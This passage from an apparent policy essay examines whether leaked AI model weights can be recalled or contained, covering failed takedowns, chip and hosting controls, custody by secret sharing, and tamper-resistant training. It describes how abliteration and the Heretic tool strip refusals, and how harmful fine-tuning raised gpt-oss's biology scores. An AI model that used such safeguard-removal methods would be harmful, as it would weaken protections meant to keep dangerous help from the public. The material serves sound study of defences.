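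In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in the training data for such models. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway acted days after a Berkeley researcher asked why the model was still available, but called the removal a "planned deprecation". In November 2025, a community copy on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed a count of 2.36 million, apparently monthly downloads. Another copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was still up in July 2026.

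A more recent case is VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that generates up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. Microsoft deleted the seven-billion-weight version in early September 2025. It said people had misused the tool and that it had disabled the code repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", according to a statement reproduced on a backup page at PyPI (2025), a library of Python software. By then, volunteers had saved both the code and the model. According to Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, its copy came from an upload made one day before the deletion. Microsoft's GitHub page still listed the speech demonstration as disabled in May 2026, but Hugging Face had a copy of the deleted model in August, 11 months after Microsoft withdrew it.

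These figures are minimums, since the copies may well stay online for years more. They also come from models that people wanted. A withdrawn model that nobody had noticed could have disappeared without a record, so these cases don't prove that every recall fails.

They also don't show what happens when a developer fights for removal. WizardLM-2's licence let anyone redistribute it, so Microsoft had little basis for demanding that others delete their copies. The same is true of Mage-Flow, a Microsoft image model that disappeared from Hugging Face around the end of July 2026. The owner of one mirror, *Mage-Flow* on Hugging Face, offers to remove it if a rights holder asks. Meta did try to get copies of LLaMA removed, and GitHub blocked hundreds of repositories, but the torrents kept working.

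The founders might have a short time to recall a published file. A one-terabyte file takes about two and a quarter hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a founder published it on a single site and the site removed it within the hour, most downloaders would have only part of it. The founders could arrange emergency removals with large hosting sites in advance, but a founder who used a torrent or prepared several mirrors beforehand would defeat this plan.

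Removing a model after its release mostly makes it harder for casual users to find. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Many were still there in November.

### The chips a copy needs

A leaked model is useless without computers to run it. Suppose it has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The weights alone take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and

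1,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5.2,

so they need at least six AI chips with 192 gigabytes each. The model also needs memory for the conversations it is processing, so an operator would probably use a standard server with eight chips.

This puts a frontier model out of reach of most individuals, but compression can reduce the number of chips needed. At four bits per weight, the file is 500 gigabytes and fits on three chips. At one bit, the extreme compression described earlier, it would fit on one.

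A patient user may not need AI chips. A server can hold the weights in ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower to read. If it reads 400 gigabytes a second and the model uses all 1,000 gigabytes of its weights for every token, each token takes 2.5 seconds and a 2,000-token answer takes 83 minutes. But many large models, such as WizardLM-2, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. If each token needs 3 per cent of the weights, the same server could produce 13 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person to use comfortably.

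Chip controls are better at limiting how many people can use a leaked model at once. Suppose an eight-chip server produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. It could then give about 86,000 answers a day, each 2,000 tokens long, which is almost enough for the ministry of 10,000 staff in the earlier example. A national service that gave a billion such answers a day would need about 11,600 servers, or 93,000 chips. The controls could therefore delay a government that wanted to use the model across its economy or run thousands of copies as researchers. They would do little against a ministry, a laboratory or a well-funded criminal group that needed only one server.

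Even large users have ways around American export controls on chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 despite the controls. Chinese firms this year bought more than a million Nvidia gaming cards, which fall just under the limits. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips.

The largest gap in the American rules is renting. They restrict sales of the best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data to some 300 rented servers over the internet could have taken months. Someone with a leaked model could carry it to rented chips on a single drive.

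Hosting rules could close part of this gap. A government could require data centres to check who their customers are, report large rentals, and refuse to serve models on a prohibited list. These rules would work best against companies that openly sell access to a model. In May 2026, for example, Featherless' page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) still advertised the model that Microsoft had withdrawn two years earlier, and a regulator could easily have found that page.

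A customer who rents a bare server is harder to catch. The data centre could compare the hashes of stored files with the founders' list, but even slight fine-tuning changes the hash, and encryption hides the file. The founders have no authority over Norway, Malaysia or Singapore, but they have some influence because all three depend on imported chips. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

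Chip controls and hosting rules catch almost no small student models. A student distilled for one skill might run on a laptop, and its hash would not be on the founders' list because they never had custody of its weights.

### Removing the safeguards

Anyone with a readable copy of the model can quickly remove its trained refusals, so the founders can't count on them to limit the harm from a leak. One popular method, abliteration, compares a model's activations on prompts it refuses with those on prompts it answers, finds the direction in which they differ, and alters the weights to suppress that direction. A free program called Heretic automates this. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times used Heretic to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Heretic's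 creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May, ten times as many as in 2024. The publisher of an open model also usually can't see what users do on their own machines, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out. Anthropic runs Claude itself and provides access through an API, so it could ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development.

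A more serious attacker would also train the model to be better at causing harm. OpenAI tried this on its own open model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

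They first used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, some of which involved finding errors that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a test system to find hidden text.

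The biology training made a clear difference, partly because the model no longer refused. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, the altered model scored about the same on average as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It still fell short of human experts at correcting protocols. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others.

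The cybersecurity training achieved little. On the hardest challenges, the model's improvement was within the margin of error, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three quarters of them. In simulated networks that required a whole attack, both the model and o3 scored 0 per cent unless they received hints. Most of the model's failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which a few hundred exercises did not fix.

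OpenAI counted these results in favour of the release. They are reassuring about gpt-oss but provide little evidence about a leaked frontier model. The harmful training mostly drew out abilities the model already had, so a more capable model would start with more ability and might lack the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back. Open models have also improved since. Moonshot claims that its open Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News, though it concedes that K3 trails the top American models overall.

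### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Abliteration and fine-tuning work because a model trained to refuse still has the underlying knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that might teach skills relevant to biological weapons.

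The filter first looked for words from a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". It kept documents that contained fewer than two, which were over 90 per cent of the total. The strict version discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier read the suspicious documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation for training and did no measurable harm to the models' unrelated abilities.

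Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often far fewer. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This is a large improvement, but it looks smaller as a price. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the attack takes

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or less than nine hours on one H100. At $3 an hour, that costs about $26. An attacker would also need to collect the text and would probably make several attempts, but a government could easily afford a hundred or a thousand times as much training. The experiments don't show how long the resistance would last against that.

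The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this weakness by adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. None of their defences stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieval.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half and filtered out some hazardous material, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same cuts. The two results are compatible, because halving the data is much milder than removing a subject, but they suggest that a filter has to be thorough to have any effect.

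The nine founders would have to filter the data before training, so filtering can't help with a model that has already leaked. It would also remove knowledge that the project's own medical researchers want. One solution is to train two models, keep the complete one under the strictest custody, and give testers and outside governments only the filtered one. This would be expensive, and it would work better for biology than for programming, where defenders and attackers need mostly the same skills.

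Another idea is to make the file useless without permission. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that people could run on their own machines but that would give good answers only if its owner issued a digital token for each prompt. In joint custody, each token could require six founders' signatures. If the program only checks the token before running the model, anyone with the file can delete the check, so the permission must be built into the computation in such a way that removing it would ruin the model.

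Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if a strong form of program obfuscation exists for the model, though nobody has made it practical for large models. They also prove that no scheme is perfect against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved queries. Their working version instead fingerprints the model and punishes unauthorised use afterwards with financial penalties, which a state that stole the weights would never have agreed to.

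### What fades and what doesn't

A lead over competitors disappears when others catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had put the lag at six to twelve months. If the founders' model were an ordinary frontier model, a leaked copy would probably be no better than open models within a year.

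The founders' model is supposed to be much further ahead, so a leaked copy would stay useful for longer. Forethought's plan might extend that period. If outside states keep their promise not to train frontier models, fewer developers will be trying to overtake the leaked model, so it could remain the best one outside the project for years.

Repeated losses are worse than a single one because each new leak renews the thief's advantage. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's models would be about 13 months behind America's if computing power were all that mattered, about twice the actual lag. It also cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which credits distillation with closing roughly half the gap. The published exchange counts are not enough to establish so large a role. If the institute is right, distillation roughly halves every American model's lead, and stopping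 one campaign would change little unless the defences also held for the next model.

A leaked model's capability to cause harm does not depend on how it compares with newer models. If it can help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, it will still be able to when better models exist. Its users may get more from it as they find better ways to fine-tune it and give it better tools. More people will also be able to run it as hardware gets cheaper. If the price of suitable hardware halved every two years, a server that costs $300,000 today would cost about $9,400 in ten years.

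Some absolute harms shrink as defences improve. A leaked model that finds weaknesses in today's software will find fewer once defenders have used a stronger model to repair them. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter described by CBS News that open models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, and that governments should not ban them. This argument is strongest for software that updates itself and weakest for old hospital equipment that nobody maintains. Biological defences take longer still, because a population can't be vaccinated overnight.

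The distinction also matters when founders compare a leak with what is already public. Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the harm gpt-oss could add beyond that of existing models, partly because a developer can do so little after a release, but they warned against considering only this added harm. Suppose each of ten successive open models is 5 per cent more capable than the best one before it. Each release would look harmless compared with the previous one, but the tenth model would be about 63 per cent more capable than the best model available before the first release.

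### The routes compared

In the table, E marks an answer supported by cases or experiments, and R marks an answer based on reasoning. Some of the experiments used small models.

| Route | Stop further loss? | Destroy copies? | Limit their use? | Fades with time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Partly, by closing accounts (E) | Only if the student's owner cooperates (R) | Weakly, since a student can be small (R) | The lead does (E), dangerous skills mostly don't (R) |
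| Recovering weights from answers | Yes, for the known attack on the final layer (E) | No (R) | Little need, since one layer can't run alone (R) | Yes, if the project trains a new model (R) |
| Rebuilding a model from some of its layers | Partly, by changing the weights so that old parts no longer fit (E) | Only if the holder cooperates (R) | Until the holder can afford the retraining (E) | As for distillation once the model is complete (R) |
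| Readable copy kept by a host, tester or government | Only for later models (R) | Only if the holder cooperates, and without full proof (R) | Chip controls limit scale (R), trained refusals don't last (E) | The lead does (E), dangerous skills mostly don't (R) |
| Encrypted copy on protected hardware | Yes, by refusing to renew approval (R) | In effect, by wiping the key (R) | Yes, while the hardware holds (R) | No need |
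| Publication | Only for later models (R) | No, once others have downloaded it (E) | Chip controls limit scale (R), trained refusals don't last (E) | The lead does (E), dangerous skills mostly don't (R) |

The loss is about as reversible whether a copy is private or published, but a private copy leaves the founders more room to act. They know, or can find out, who holds it, and can offer that party something in return for keeping it secret. A ministry that has kept a copy also has reasons not to share the advantage. After publication, the founders would have to deal with thousands of people whose names they don't know.

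### New keys and new models

Changing the custody rules helps if a thief has taken fewer shares than they need. In the two-of-three example, which uses arithmetic modulo 11, the secret 7 is the value of the line 7 + 3x at x = 0, and the keyholders have the shares 10, 2 and 5. If someone steals the first share, the keyholders can add a random line that passes through zero, such as 4x, to get 7 + 7x. Their new shares are 3, 10 and 6, and the secret is still 7. If the thief later steals the second keyholder's new share, both stolen shares are 10, so they give a flat line and the wrong secret, 10.

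The nine founders could refresh their shares every month, so that a spy would have to steal six in the same month. Cryptographers call this proactive secret sharing. Each founder would have to delete its old share, because six old shares still work together. Refreshing the shares doesn't affect a readable copy that somebody has already made.

Training a new model can restore somewhat more. Layers that a founder had kept from a split model would not fit a new model trained from a different random start. They would probably still fit the old model after light fine-tuning, which changes most weights only slightly. People may also have used leaked weights to find prompts that defeat the refusals of the project's service. Switching the service to a new model could give it some protection, though some of those prompts would probably still work.

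The founders would regain their lead only if the new model were clearly better than the leaked one and they kept control of it. Losing control of one model would therefore put them under pressure to build a more powerful one quickly, with less time for testing, which is the kind of race joint custody is meant to spare its members.
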